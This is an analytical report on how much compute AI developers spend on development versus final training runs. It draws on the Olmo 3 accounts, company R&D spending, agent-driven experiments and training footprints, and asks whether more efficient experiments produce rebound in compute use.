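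Several research groups do expect or encourage more searching. Li and colleagues present it as an advantage of merging that it allows more search trials. Xie and colleagues hope that Chameleon will make mixture selection affordable for academic laboratories, and a laboratory that previously chose its mixture by hand would then use more compute on the search. If updates took less compute, developers could also change their data more often. If each change needed as many runs as the average in Chen, Murray and colleagues' test, 832 proxy runs would cover about 19 changes with full reuse instead of five.

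The searches in the papers have grown. LinMix's swarm for 288 domains took about 7 × 10²⁰ operations, roughly 15 times as many as RegMix's swarm if RegMix's proxies had 15 million parameters. It also covered 17 times as many domains, so the compute per domain barely changed. Researchers may be using better methods to divide their data more finely, which would be consistent with rebound. But Baniecki and colleagues chose 288 domains partly to show where older methods fail, and a developer preparing a model for release may not need so many.

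## Measured totals: the development of OLMo 2 and Olmo 3

The Allen Institute for AI has twice measured the compute it used to develop its open language models, in March 2025 for OLMo 2 and several earlier models, and in May 2026 for Olmo 3. Between the two studies, its development compute rose tenfold while its methods for choosing data mixtures improved. Few other developers have published anything comparable, so these studies are the best available record of how one laboratory's use of compute changed as its experiments became more efficient.

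### How the teams measured power

In the earlier study, Morrison, Na and colleagues recorded the power draw of the GPUs in one server more than once a second throughout each run, then multiplied by the number of servers. The models trained on 2 to 128 servers, each with eight H100s, so in the largest runs the readings covered less than 1% of the GPUs. Servers in a training run work in step, so one is probably a fair sample of the rest. The team also multiplied by the data centre's PUE, 1.2 for their cluster in Texas and 1.12 for the one in Iowa.

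Morrison, Smith and Strubell logged GPU power in much the same way for Olmo 3, but they also applied the factor of 1.74 for server overhead. A GPU that draws 600 watts in Texas therefore counts as 720 watts in the earlier study and 1,253 watts in the later one. Comparing energy totals between the studies requires removing this factor. It does not affect GPU hours, and it does not change development's share of a study's energy because it applies equally to development and final runs.

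Some of the Olmo 3 figures are based on an assumed power draw. For example, the energy listed for the GPUs that generated practice answers during reinforcement learning in the final runs works out to exactly 600 watts per GPU.

### OLMo 2 and earlier models

Morrison, Na and colleagues counted 813 development runs. In these runs the developers tried to make training more stable, compared ways of setting a model's initial parameters, and chose training settings and data mixtures. The study gives no separate total for the mixture experiments.

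| Size of model under development | Runs | GPU hours | Energy (MWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 billion parameters | 20 | 29,000 | 19 |
| 1 billion | 227 | 164,000 | 109 |
| 7 billion | 375 | 269,000 | 196 |
| 13 billion | 156 | 191,000 | 116 |
| 7 billion, of which 1 billion active | 35 | 27,000 | 19 |
| Total | 813 | 680,000 | 459 |

The average run took about 840 GPU hours, or a little over four days on one server. The models with 7 and 13 billion parameters used about two-thirds of the total GPU hours. The proxy runs in most data-mixing papers are much smaller, often taking less than one GPU hour each.

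The final training runs used 913 MWh. They produced 13 models, the largest of which was OLMo 2 13B, trained on 5.6 trillion tokens.

### Olmo 3

Olmo 3 comes in two sizes, 7 and 32 billion parameters, each with a version that answers directly and a version that first reasons in steps. Morrison, Smith and Strubell counted 6.85 million GPU hours for development and 1.49 million for the final runs.

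| Item | GPU hours | Energy (GWh) | Carbon dioxide (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final training runs | 1.49 million | 1.9 | 647 |
| Development | 6.85 million | 8.3 | 2,757 |
| Generating training data | 4.87 million, on AMD chips | 2.0 | 675 |
| Manufacturing the hardware | – | – | 172 |
| Total | – | 12.3 | 4,251 |

The study does not list energy for development or data generation separately, so those two entries are the carbon figures divided by the Texas grid's 0.332 kg per kWh. The total emissions equal those from a year's electricity use in about 847 American homes.

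The data-generation row is the least certain. The team ran that work on Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, but the row's carbon figure matches a calculation that uses the Texas cluster's overhead, PUE and grid intensity. The row also leaves out some synthetic data. According to *Olmo 3*, the developers generated part of the synthetic data with OpenAI's models, which ran on OpenAI's computers.

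Development's share varied by stage. After pretraining, the developers ran mid-training, a shorter stage on 100 billion tokens of carefully chosen text, and then extended the models to longer documents. They then fine-tuned the models on example answers, trained them on preferences between answers, and finally used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers to problems.

| Stage | Final runs (GPU hours) | Development (GPU hours) | Development's share |
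|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 1,284,762 | 2,789,689 | 68.5% |
| Mid-training and data mixing | 62,183 | 2,418,870 | 97.5% |
| Fine-tuning on examples | 21,293 | 278,342 | 92.9% |
| Preference training | 1,947 | 65,322 | 97.1% |
| Reinforcement learning: updating the model | 35,605 | 467,444 | 92.9% |
| Reinforcement learning: generating answers | 79,537 | 830,044 | 91.3% |
| Total | 1,485,329 | 6,849,711 | 82.2% |

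Development's 97.5% share of the hours for mid-training and data mixing partly reflects how the team grouped the work. The final hours in that row equal the combined hours of the mid-training and long-document runs. But the proportions chosen in the mixture experiments also affected the pretraining run, whose 1.28 million hours are in the row above. Development accounts for 79.5% of the two rows combined.

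The final mid-training run of the seven-billion-parameter model took 4,848 GPU hours, so the development work listed under mid-training and data mixing used as much compute as 500 such runs. The development work listed under pretraining used as much as 12 complete pretraining runs of the same model.

Final runs also include some wasted compute. At the speed the developers eventually reached, pretraining the 32-billion-parameter model on 5.5 trillion tokens would have taken about 780,000 GPU hours, but Morrison, Smith and Strubell counted 1.05 million. Crashes, restarts and slower early training probably explain most of the difference, which is more than the GPU hours used to pretrain the smaller model.

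Hours are only a rough guide to energy in the reinforcement-learning rows, because the GPUs that updated the model spent about three-quarters of their time waiting for new answers and drew only 130 to 220 watts. Over the whole project, however, development used 80.9% of the GPU energy, almost the same as its share of the hours.

### Correcting the comparison

Morrison, Smith and Strubell write that development rose from about 50% of total compute in the earlier study to 82.2%, an increase of roughly 65%. They misstate the earlier result. Morrison, Na and colleagues had found that the impact of development was about 50% of that of *training*, meaning the final runs:

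$$\frac{459}{913} = 50\%$$

As a share of the total, which is how the later study expresses its 82.2%, development took only a third of the energy:

$$\frac{459}{459 + 913} = 33\%$$

The corresponding figure for GPU hours is 41%, because Morrison, Na and colleagues give a total of 1.65 million:

$$\frac{680{,}000}{1{,}650{,}000} = 41\%$$

The 41% share for development is probably too high. Subtracting development from the 1.65 million GPU hours leaves 970,000 for the final runs, which would then have averaged 941 watts per GPU, including cooling. An H100 running constantly at its rated 700 watts would reach only 840 watts with a PUE of 1.2. The 1.65 million hours therefore seem to leave out some of the final training, perhaps the model that the institute trained on LUMI, a supercomputer in Finland.

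The 33% also depends on what counts as a final run. Six of the 13 models were unreleased and served internal experiments, but the study lists their 84 MWh under final training. Counting them as development would raise development's share of the energy to 40%. The energy figures for the 13-billion-parameter model are also lower than its reported emissions imply, but using the implied energy only lowers development's share from 33.5% to 32.8%.

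| Measure | OLMo 2 and earlier | Olmo 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Development energy divided by final-run energy | 0.5 | 4.3 |
| Development's share of energy | 33% | 81% |
| Development's share of GPU hours | 41% | 82% |

The mistake therefore makes the increase look smaller than it was. Development's share of GPU hours doubled, and its share of energy rose by a factor of 2.4.

Development energy appears to have risen 18-fold, from 459 MWh to 8,300 MWh, but the later figure includes a factor of 1.74. Without that factor, it is about 4,770 MWh and the rise is 10.4-fold, in line with the tenfold rise in GPU hours. The energy for final runs, also calculated without the factor, rose by only about a fifth.

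Morrison, Smith and Strubell report about eight times the emissions of the earlier study and attribute the increase to larger models and a more complex development process. Without the overhead factor, the ratio is about five.

### The $2.75 million figure

*Olmo 3* puts the cost of its 32-billion-parameter model at $2.75 million, based on renting 1,024 H100s at $2 per GPU hour for the 56 days from the start of training to the evaluation of the first reasoning version. The developers say they spent most of that time applying their best recipe to the model, after working it out on models with seven billion parameters or fewer.

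| What is counted | GPU hours | Cost at $2 per hour |
|---|---|---|
| The 32-billion-parameter model, 56 days | 1.38 million | $2.75 million |
| Final runs for both sizes | 1.49 million | $2.97 million |
| Development for both sizes | 6.85 million | $13.70 million |
| Final runs and development for both sizes | 8.34 million | $16.67 million |

The full cost is about six times the published figure, but it covers two model sizes instead of one. The development cost can't be cleanly divided between them because the larger model used a recipe developed on smaller ones. None of these figures includes salaries or the 4.87 million hours on AMD chips.

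The $2.75 million also includes some experiments. For fine-tuning, the developers tried four values of the learning rate, which controls how strongly each training step changes the model. Each run used 256 GPUs for 36 hours, or about 9,200 GPU hours. Morrison, Smith and Strubell list two runs of about that length as final training, because the developers merged the resulting models. The other two would then count as development, although all four used the same number of GPUs for the same time.

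### How much of this was mixture testing

The developers chose the pretraining mixture with swarms of proxy models, using the method and the 30-million-parameter proxies that Chen, Murray and colleagues later described in *Olmix*. They worked in three rounds:

1. They weighted 24 topics of web text, and the main sources against one another. Their own web data were not ready, so they used an older public dataset and expected the preferences to carry over.
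2. They fixed web text at 75% and code at 25%, and searched only for the best shares of the programming languages.
3. They added 24 topics of academic PDFs, which they finished preparing much later than the other sources, and kept the earlier proportions.

*Olmo 3* does not state the number of proxy runs, but gives a rule of thumb of five per domain. With 24 web topics, 15 programming languages and 24 PDF topics, that comes to about 315 runs, plus some for the main sources. At the speed that Baniecki and colleagues measured for proxies of this size, 315 runs would take about 200 GPU hours.

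For mid-training, the developers used larger experiments. In what they call a microanneal, they continued training a partly trained model on five billion tokens from a candidate dataset and five billion from the web, then compared the result with a run on ten billion tokens of web text alone. They ran 80 microanneals to assess 25 sources of mathematical text. They also ran five rounds of what they call integration tests, in which they trained a model on a full candidate mixture of 100 billion tokens.

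The next table gives estimated GPU hours for these experiments, assuming that the mid-training experiments used the seven-billion-parameter model, every microanneal ran for ten billion tokens, and each integration round took one run.

| Experiments | Calculation | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy swarms for pretraining | 315 × 0.6 | 200 |
| Checks of the pretraining mixture with 1-billion-parameter models | 16 × 420 to 730 | 7,000 to 12,000 |
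| Microanneals for mathematics | 80 × 485 | 39,000 |
| Integration tests | 5 × 4,848 | 24,000 |
| Total | | 70,000 to 75,000 |

These experiments account for about 3% of the 2.42 million development hours for mid-training and data mixing. The developers also ran microanneals for code, question answering and reasoning, and experiments on longer documents, but *Olmo 3* does not give enough detail to estimate their total hours. Even if the estimates above were several times too low, most of the hours would remain unexplained.

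Even if each proxy run had taken ten times as long as estimated, the swarms would still have used less than 0.1% of the hours in that row. For the pretraining mixture, the developers used far more compute to check their choices on one-billion-parameter models than to search for them.

### Whether the increase is backfire

The savings from better swarm methods were much too small to have directly caused the tenfold rise in development hours, although such a rise in a period when mixture methods improved resembles the effect Jevons described. If the developers had recalculated the whole mixture in each of the three rounds, the same rule of thumb would have required about 630 proxy runs instead of 315. Keeping the earlier proportions therefore saved about 190 GPU hours. Extra use equal to a hundred times that saving would explain only 0.3% of the 6.17 million additional hours.

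Microanneals are a better candidate. Each one trains on a tenth as many tokens as a full mid-training run, and the developers write that this let them test many kinds of data quickly and in parallel. The 80 microanneals for mathematics used about as much compute as eight full runs. Whether that saved compute depends on what the developers would have done otherwise, which nobody recorded. Microanneals saved two-thirds of the compute if the developers would have tested the 25 sources with 25 full runs, but doubled it if they would have made only four full runs and relied on judgement for the rest.

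The institute had already introduced microanneals with OLMo 2, so they also do not clearly separate the two studies. For Olmo 3, it extended them from mathematics to other skills and added matching runs on web text for comparison. The compute and energy needed per test probably did not fall much between the two projects, so any response to a reduction would have been delayed.

Morrison, Smith and Strubell call the increase "a direct consequence of adding more pipeline stages" and do not attribute it to cheaper experiments. Each stage has its own data, settings and design decisions. They count at least six development cycles for Olmo 3, compared with one for a model that is only pretrained. They expect development's share to keep growing, and say AI systems that run training experiments automatically could increase it further.

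Additional stages explain only part of the increase. Fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning took 1.64 million development hours, about 27% of the rise even if the earlier study had included none. Extending the models to longer documents was also new, but its hours are part of the mid-training row and cannot be separated. The institute also used much more compute to develop pretraining, a stage it had always had. Development took 2.79 million hours in the pretraining row alone, four times the total for all development in the earlier study, and made up 68.5% of that row's hours, compared with 33 or 41% in the earlier study.

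Some of those hours probably went to long trial runs. *Olmo 3* mentions five preliminary pretraining runs. Together they would have taken 1.17 million GPU hours if each had been a complete run of the seven-billion-parameter model, but they may have been much shorter.

Larger models explain less than they seem to. The biggest model grew from 13 to 32 billion parameters, but the developers developed the recipe on models of at most 7 billion. A larger final model should also lower development's share of the total, unless the developers run more experiments because more is at stake.

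The budget may matter more. At $2 per GPU hour, the earlier study's 1.65 million hours would cost $3.3 million, about a fifth of the $16.67 million for Olmo 3. The institute dedicated 1,024 H100s to Olmo 3 during its final training, and that many chips would take 339 days to provide Olmo 3's 8.34 million hours. If the institute had reserved a cluster of about that size for a year and kept it busy, development would have filled whatever hours the final runs left, however efficient the experiments were. Neither study reports how long the institute had reserved its chips or how often they were idle, so this is a guess.

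The number of runs would help distinguish between these explanations. Morrison, Na and colleagues reported 813 runs, averaging 840 GPU hours each, but Morrison, Smith and Strubell did not report a count. If the average stayed the same, 6.85 million GPU hours would be about 8,200 runs, ten times as many as before. That would be consistent with rebound if the developers had also made each kind of test more efficient. If there were still 813 runs, the average would be 8,400 GPU hours, which would point to larger experiments.

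Even with that count, there would be nothing to compare Olmo 3 with, because the institute did not develop a second version using the older methods. The two studies show that development compute increased greatly despite more efficient mixture experiments, but they do not show that the increase would have been smaller without the more efficient experiments.

Morrison, Na and colleagues raised the Jevons paradox in connection with using models after release, but did not apply it to their own 813 experiments. Developers had begun training small models for much longer, and the resulting models were cheap to run and good enough for many new uses. The team suggested that total use might grow as a result, which "may be an instance of Jevons' Paradox".

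### Recommendations on reporting

Morrison, Smith and Strubell make four recommendations. Developers should report resource use for every stage, including data generation. They should also report the resources used in development, even if only as a multiple of those used in the final training run. They should disclose the efficiency, cooling and power sources of their data centres. Manufacturers should publish the environmental impact of making GPUs.

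The multiple is easy to calculate, and it would have prevented the mistake in the team's own comparison, because "development used 0.5 times the energy of the final runs" is hard to confuse with half of the total. For Olmo 3, the multiple is 4.3 for energy and 4.6 for GPU hours. The team argues that its detailed accounts refute the claim that such reporting is impractical, though an academic institute that publishes its data and code has fewer secrets to protect than a company.

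A multiple of the final run would not be enough to detect rebound, because it also rises when each experiment gets larger or the final run gets smaller. Developers would also need to report the number of runs and the hours they took, as Morrison, Na and colleagues did for each model size. These reports would need separate entries for proxy swarms, microanneals and full-length tests.

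## Company accounts: research compute at the largest AI laboratories

The largest AI companies use far more compute than the Allen Institute, but they don't publish logs of their experiments. Outsiders have to estimate the companies' research compute from share prospectuses and press reports about spending.

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates how much of the spending on research and development (R&D) compute at OpenAI and two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, went to the final training runs of released models. The dollar amounts for final runs below are the paper's percentages multiplied by each company's R&D compute spending.

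| Company | Spending period | R&D compute | Final runs | Final runs' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | $480 million | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | $32 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | $27 million | 12.3% |

### How reliable the shares are

MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their R&D compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. The OpenAI row is an earlier estimate by Epoch AI, which compared total spending from press reports with the estimated cost of training the models OpenAI released between April 2024 and March 2025. OpenAI owned few chips in 2024, so its cloud bills cover nearly all the compute it used.

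For all three companies, the cost of the final runs is an estimate. Denain and Wu converted each model's operations into GPU hours and then dollars, assuming 15 to 35% utilisation in pretraining and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU hour. Across these ranges, the estimated cost of the same run varies by a factor of 4.7. For reinforcement learning, they give a utilisation of 5 to 20% in the main text but 1 to 10% in the appendix. Using typical values from the appendix range would roughly triple the estimated cost of reinforcement learning.

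Final runs would still take less than half of the spending at OpenAI or Z.ai if they cost four times the estimate. MiniMax's share is less certain because it depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Leaving out the Hailuo models reduces the share to 12.2%, but that is too low because the total still includes research on them. Epoch AI also lists $142 million of R&D compute for MiniMax in the first nine months of 2025 alone, so the table's twelve-month total of $141 million is too low unless the two figures count different things.

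Z.ai's total covers only the compute it bought from other companies. Including the hardware it owns would probably lower final runs' share of the total further.

The remaining 77 to 90% includes synthetic data generation, basic research and the training of unreleased models, as well as experiments. Morrison and colleagues note that development's 82% share for Olmo 3 falls within this range, but their figure covers one family of models, while the range covers whole companies.

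None of these accounts lists data mixing separately. The mixture experiments that can be identified for Olmo 3 took about 1% of its development hours. If OpenAI's took the same share of the $4.5 billion that did not go to final runs, they cost $45 million in 2024. At $2 per GPU hour, that would be 22.5 million hours, more than twice as many as the whole Olmo 3 project used for training and development. There is no particular reason to expect OpenAI's share to match Olmo 3's, so these figures only give an idea of the scale.

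Denain and Wu also considered whether companies that trail the leaders need fewer experiments because they can copy what already works. MiniMax's higher share for final runs fits this idea, and Anthropic has accused MiniMax of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude models as training data. But Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, and three companies are too few to settle the question. Epoch AI points out that both Chinese companies spend much more on experiments than on final runs, so learning from others has not removed the need to experiment.

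### Why money, GPU hours and operations give different shares

Denain and Wu warn that their percentages measure spending, not computation. Experiments usually have lower utilisation than final runs because chips sit idle between jobs, jobs fail and researchers stop to fix errors. If the rest of the research had half the utilisation of the final runs, on the same chips, final runs would account for 18% of OpenAI's research computation instead of 9.6%. The share would be 37% for MiniMax and 22% for Z.ai.

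Counting operations would narrow the gap between development and final runs, because a chip with lower utilisation does fewer operations per hour. Morrison and colleagues conclude from the same observation that it would widen the gap.

The shares diverge further if a company keeps its newest chips for final runs. In the invented example below, final runs use H100s at $3 per hour, 40% utilisation and 600 watts. All other research uses older A100s at $1.50 per hour, 20% utilisation and 300 watts.

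| Measure | Final runs | Other research | Final runs' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | $10 million | $90 million | 10% |
| GPU hours | 3.3 million | 60 million | 5% |
| Operations | 4.7 × 10²⁴ | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 26% |
| Energy used by the GPUs | 2 GWh | 18 GWh | 10% |

Spending and energy give the same result here only because the A100s cost half as much per hour and draw half as much power.

### Dividing a limited stock of chips

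Laboratories need chips for serving users as well as for R&D. Epoch AI estimates that three companies divided their compute spending differently between these uses in 2025. R&D compute here includes final training runs.

| Company | Period | R&D compute | Serving users | R&D's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Full year | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| MiniMax | January to September | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
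| Z.ai | January to June | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

The Anthropic figures are the least certain, because they come from press reports of the company's own projections.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, describe a company that first decides how much compute to use for final training and for serving users, and how much research it wants to do. It then chooses the cheapest combination of research compute and staff that will produce that much research.

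Until the company buys more chips, the chip hours that a more efficient mixture search frees on its full cluster go to the next most valuable job. That might be a reinforcement learning experiment, a longer final run or serving customers faster.

Chips moved in this way at OpenAI in August 2026. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), the company restricted work on its Astra model after early evidence that the model might have critical hacking capabilities. Over the following week, the number of GPUs assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the number assigned to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall. These percentages imply that about a quarter of the GPUs in these workloads had been assigned to Astra-class models, and that the total fell by about 2%.

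A security restriction can free chips for other work, just as an efficiency gain can. The episode suggests that most of the GPU hours saved by a better mixture method would be back in use within days. But it covers only one week and one kind of training, and reassigning chips does not always go so smoothly. When OpenAI shut down part of its training infrastructure in July, its compute for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams changed how they worked.

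The stock of chips grows over longer periods. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's spending on R&D compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, even though GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's. For 2026, the company has committed about $50 billion to compute of all kinds, roughly three times its 2025 budget by Epoch AI's estimate.

More efficient experiments may have encouraged some of this spending, but so may new customers, new investors and competition. Estimating how demand responds to price would require knowing how many experiments OpenAI ran each year and how much compute each one took, which spending totals don't show. If OpenAI bought fewer chips, other companies might buy them instead, since Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10 to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

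### AI agents that run experiments

Researchers at OpenAI increasingly delegate work to AI agents, programs that can write code, start training runs and check the results with little supervision. By mid-August 2026 the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. The figure reached $2,400 in October, according to the company's November follow-up report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, as summarised in The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). This fourfold rise in about two months is consistent with the growth rate in Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. The heaviest users reached $23,000 a day, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026).

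In October, the agents worked an average of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day. They completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, though researchers may also have become better at choosing which tasks to hand over.

The number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August 2026, in data going back to January 2025. It rose along with the use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, but the company notes that its available compute also grew significantly over the same period. Either could explain the increase. The count doesn't measure how large the experiments were.

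Agents can increase compute use without any gain in compute efficiency. In the earlier example, a proxy run uses 10 GPU hours at $2 each and $20 of a researcher's time. If an agent reduces the labour cost to $2, the full price falls from $40 to $22, but the run still takes 10 GPU hours. A developer with an elasticity of 0.5 would run 35% more experiments and use 35% more GPU hours. With an elasticity of 1.3, both would rise to 2.2 times their original level. Compute use rises at any elasticity above zero. As with lower chip rents, this isn't rebound in the strict sense.

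The agents also use compute. If compute makes up 60% of the list price, as Epoch AI's figures imply for Anthropic in 2025, $2,400 of use corresponds to $1,440 of compute, or 720 GPU hours at $2 each. By this rough conversion, the median OpenAI researcher's agents use more compute in a day than all of Olmo 3's proxy swarms, which took an estimated 200 GPU hours.

Agents may also prevent some waste by noticing failing training runs early and stopping them. Udinmwen reports a 79% success rate for checking training runs. In the LinMix project, preliminary work and failed jobs took a third of the GPU hours, so the savings could be substantial.

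People still choose most research directions. High-level planning made up a very small part of what OpenAI's agents wrote between January and August, and researchers interviewed for the November report criticised the agents' judgement. But they also said Codex had helped produce key pretraining insights for GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the company's latest models.

### Whether compute can replace researchers

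Whether agents and cheaper experiments increase compute use depends partly on how easily compute and research labour can replace each other. Careful thought can make some experiments unnecessary, and a large enough search can make up for a lack of good ideas. But ideas eventually need testing, and some can only be tested in large training runs.

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between compute and staff, σ, which is above 1 if a company can replace one with the other fairly easily and close to 0 if it needs both in nearly fixed proportions. They collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, covering 2014 to 2024, and looked at how the ratio of compute to staff changed as wages rose relative to the price of compute.

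They obtained two opposite results. When they measured research compute in operations, σ was 2.58, because compute had become much cheaper relative to staff and companies had shifted heavily towards it. When they counted how many experiments near the size of the largest models a company could run, σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Models had grown so quickly that each such experiment had become more expensive relative to staff, even though each operation had become cheaper.

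The second version defines the number of experiments as

$$E = x\,\frac{K_{\text{research}}}{K_{\text{training}}}$$

where the two *K*s are the compute for research and for final training. The factor *x* represents how much developers can learn from small models. If a proxy a thousandth of the size is as informative as a full-sized experiment, *x* is 1,000. A better data-mixing method raises *x* for one kind of experiment.

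Textbook production theory links σ to rebound. For small changes at fixed prices, the elasticity of demand for experiments is

$$\varepsilon = (1-s)\,\sigma + s\,\eta$$

Here *s* is compute's share of research costs, and η is the percentage by which a company expands its research when research becomes 1% cheaper. The first term covers experiments that replace labour, and the second covers additional research. The table assumes that η is 1 and *s* is 0.6, which is roughly what the share would be at Anthropic if all its staff worked on research.

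| σ | Change in research compute if experiments need 1% less | Change in research compute if labour is 1% cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | +0.63% | −0.63% |
| 0.89 | −0.04% | +0.04% |
| 0 | −0.40% | +0.40% |

The table's two columns show opposite effects on compute use. If compute and labour replace each other easily, more efficient experiments raise total compute use (backfire), while agents that make labour cheaper reduce the need for experiments. If research needs both, more efficient experiments save compute, but agents increase its use because their ideas have to be tested. In either case, the effects partly cancel out when both changes happen at once. The table leaves out the compute that the agents use.

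The middle row comes from one of Whitfill and Wu's own checks, in which they calculated compute prices differently and the first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar, but this estimate is below 1 instead of above it, and with a standard error of about 0.1 it can't be distinguished from 1.

The research compute figures are the weakest part of the data. Whitfill and Wu had no separate figures for research compute, so they used a press report about OpenAI in 2024 to assume that it was one-third of training compute at every company in every year. Denain and Wu's estimate for OpenAI in 2024 implies that other R&D cost about nine times as much as final runs. The two estimates may be based on different definitions of training.

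An error in the ratio would affect σ only if the ratio varied, which it probably did. At the Allen Institute, development used half as much energy as the final runs in one project and more than four times as much in a later one. Assuming a constant ratio is particularly damaging to the second estimate, as Whitfill and Wu acknowledge, because it fixes the number of large experiments in advance. It also puts the same training-compute figures on both sides of the equation, which helps explain why the equation fits the data almost perfectly.

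*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats labour, compute for experiments, compute for running agents and compute for training as four separate possible bottlenecks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) accepts that experiments and research labour may be strong complements, but leaves the division of compute among its uses to future research. OpenAI expects compute to matter more as agents remove other bottlenecks, which is closer to the second of Whitfill and Wu's estimates. Whitfill and Wu plan to run randomised trials, which would avoid the need to infer estimates from wages and chip prices.

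## Training footprints and token prices as evidence of rebound

Few companies publish enough about their experiments to show what happens when each experiment takes less compute. There is more evidence on two related subjects: the energy developers use to train released models, and how customers respond when AI companies cut prices.

### The 2022 forecast

Patterson and colleagues predicted in 2022 that if the whole field adopted four practices, the total carbon footprint of machine-learning training would level off and then shrink before the end of the decade.

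| Practice | Reduction |
|---|---|
| Efficient model designs | Computation falls by a factor of 5 to 10 |
| Chips made for machine learning | Energy per operation falls by a factor of 2 to 5 |
| Cloud data centres | Energy use falls by a factor of 1.4 to 2 |
| Locations with clean electricity | Emissions fall by a factor of 5 to 10 |

At the top of each range, the first three practices together cut energy use 100-fold, and all four cut emissions 1,000-fold. The paper's main example is the Transformer, a 2017 language model. By 2021, a developer could match its quality with 1/83 of the energy and 1/747 of the emissions by training a newer design, Primer, on Google's latest chips in a data centre with mostly carbon-free electricity.

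That comparison holds quality constant, but developers usually want a better model. GLaM, a later Google model, outperformed GPT-3 and took about 36% as much energy to train. Patterson and colleagues estimated that training GLaM only until it matched GPT-3 would have taken about 18% as much. Google therefore gave up 18 of the 82 percentage points it could have saved to get a better model. If GPT-3 is a fair baseline, that is a rebound of 22%, well short of backfire.

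The forecast also drew on Google's own energy use. In one week of April in 2019, 2020 and 2021, machine learning used 10 to 15% of the company's energy, although it accounted for 70 to 80% of computing operations. Patterson and colleagues took the stable share as a sign that efficiency was keeping up with demand. But Google's total energy use was growing, so machine learning's energy use must have grown too if its share was stable. The share could also have risen from 10% to 15% without leaving the reported range. Patterson and colleagues acknowledged that the spending limit on every project may have helped keep the share stable.

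The forecast could still come true in the next few years. However, Wiesner and colleagues point out that physical limits are making further gains in hardware efficiency harder and more expensive, so developers may not be able to repeat the savings from better chips.

### Training footprints from 2013 to 2025

Morand, Névéol and Ligozat (2025), in *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising*, found that training footprints grew exponentially between 2013 and 2025. They had enough information to estimate the footprints of 234 of 897 notable machine-learning models from an Epoch AI database. For 131 of these, they calculated GPU hours by multiplying the reported training time by the number of chips. For the other 103, they divided the training operations by the chip's peak speed and assumed 27% utilisation, based on models for which they could calculate GPU hours both ways.

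They then estimated energy from the chips' rated power and emissions from the average electricity mix in the developer's country. They also included a share of the emissions from manufacturing the servers. Just over half of the 234 models process language or speech, and these followed a similar trend to the rest.

For GPT-4, released in March 2023, this method gives 57 million GPU hours, 32.8 GWh of electricity and about 15,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Patterson and colleagues' figures imply about 1.3 GWh for GPT-3, trained in 2020, so GPT-4 took roughly 25 times as much energy.

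Morand and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of training energy against release date. The slope is 0.000858, presumably per day, with a standard error of 0.000084. They don't state the logarithm's base. If it is e, training energy per model rose by 37% a year, with a 95% interval of 29 to 45%. If it is 10, energy roughly doubled each year. The slopes for carbon emissions and metal depletion are similar. Release date explains only about a third of the variation in energy use, partly because developers still release small models alongside very large ones.

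The team also simulated a 25% yearly fall in the carbon intensity of electricity, starting in 2019. By 2025 each kilowatt-hour would cause 18% of its 2019 emissions, yet the footprints of new models rose. GPT-4's emissions would fall by only about half, to roughly 7,000 tonnes, because cleaner electricity for training does not reduce the 3,300 tonnes from manufacturing the hardware.

Under such a cut, emissions from electricity rise only if energy use grows by more than 33% a year. They would rise by about 3% a year if energy use grew by 37% a year, and by about 50% a year if it doubled annually. Morand and colleagues describe the trends with and without the cut as very similar, which suggests that energy use since 2019 has grown much faster than 37% a year. The cut also could not continue for long. Starting from the US average that they used for GPT-4, electricity would become as clean as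 the world's cleanest grids by about 2030, with little room for further improvement.

### Why the rise does not prove backfire

Morand and colleagues found that models trained on more efficient chips used more energy. They conclude that developers mostly used the efficiency gains to train larger models, which is consistent with rebound. But chip efficiency and training energy both rose over the same years, so they would be correlated even if neither affected the other. Comparing models released in the same year on older and newer chips would remove the shared trend. Even then, the developers with the most money probably buy the newest chips and train the largest models, and they might have trained large models on older chips too. Like Jevons's coal figures, these data don't show how much energy would have been used without the efficiency gains.

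Their measure of software efficiency is less informative. They divided training operations by the number of parameters and expected the result to fall as model designs improved. By the six-operations rule, this ratio is six times the number of training tokens for a model that uses all its parameters. It can therefore rise even if the algorithms have improved, because developers may train a small model on more tokens to get one that takes less energy to run.

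The country averages also hide the benefit of choosing a location with clean electricity, one of the four practices behind the 2022 forecast. Morand and colleagues estimated 220 tonnes of carbon dioxide for BLOOM, an open language model, compared with 50 to 80 in published assessments. They attribute the difference to their assumptions about the training location and its electricity. Most of their other estimates were close to published ones.

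Patterson and colleagues predicted the total footprint of all training, while Morand and colleagues estimated the footprint of each model. Total emissions could fall while the average per model rose if developers trained far fewer models, but this is unlikely because the number of released models in the database has generally increased. A more serious limitation is that the forecast depended on the whole field adopting the four practices, and nobody has shown that it did.

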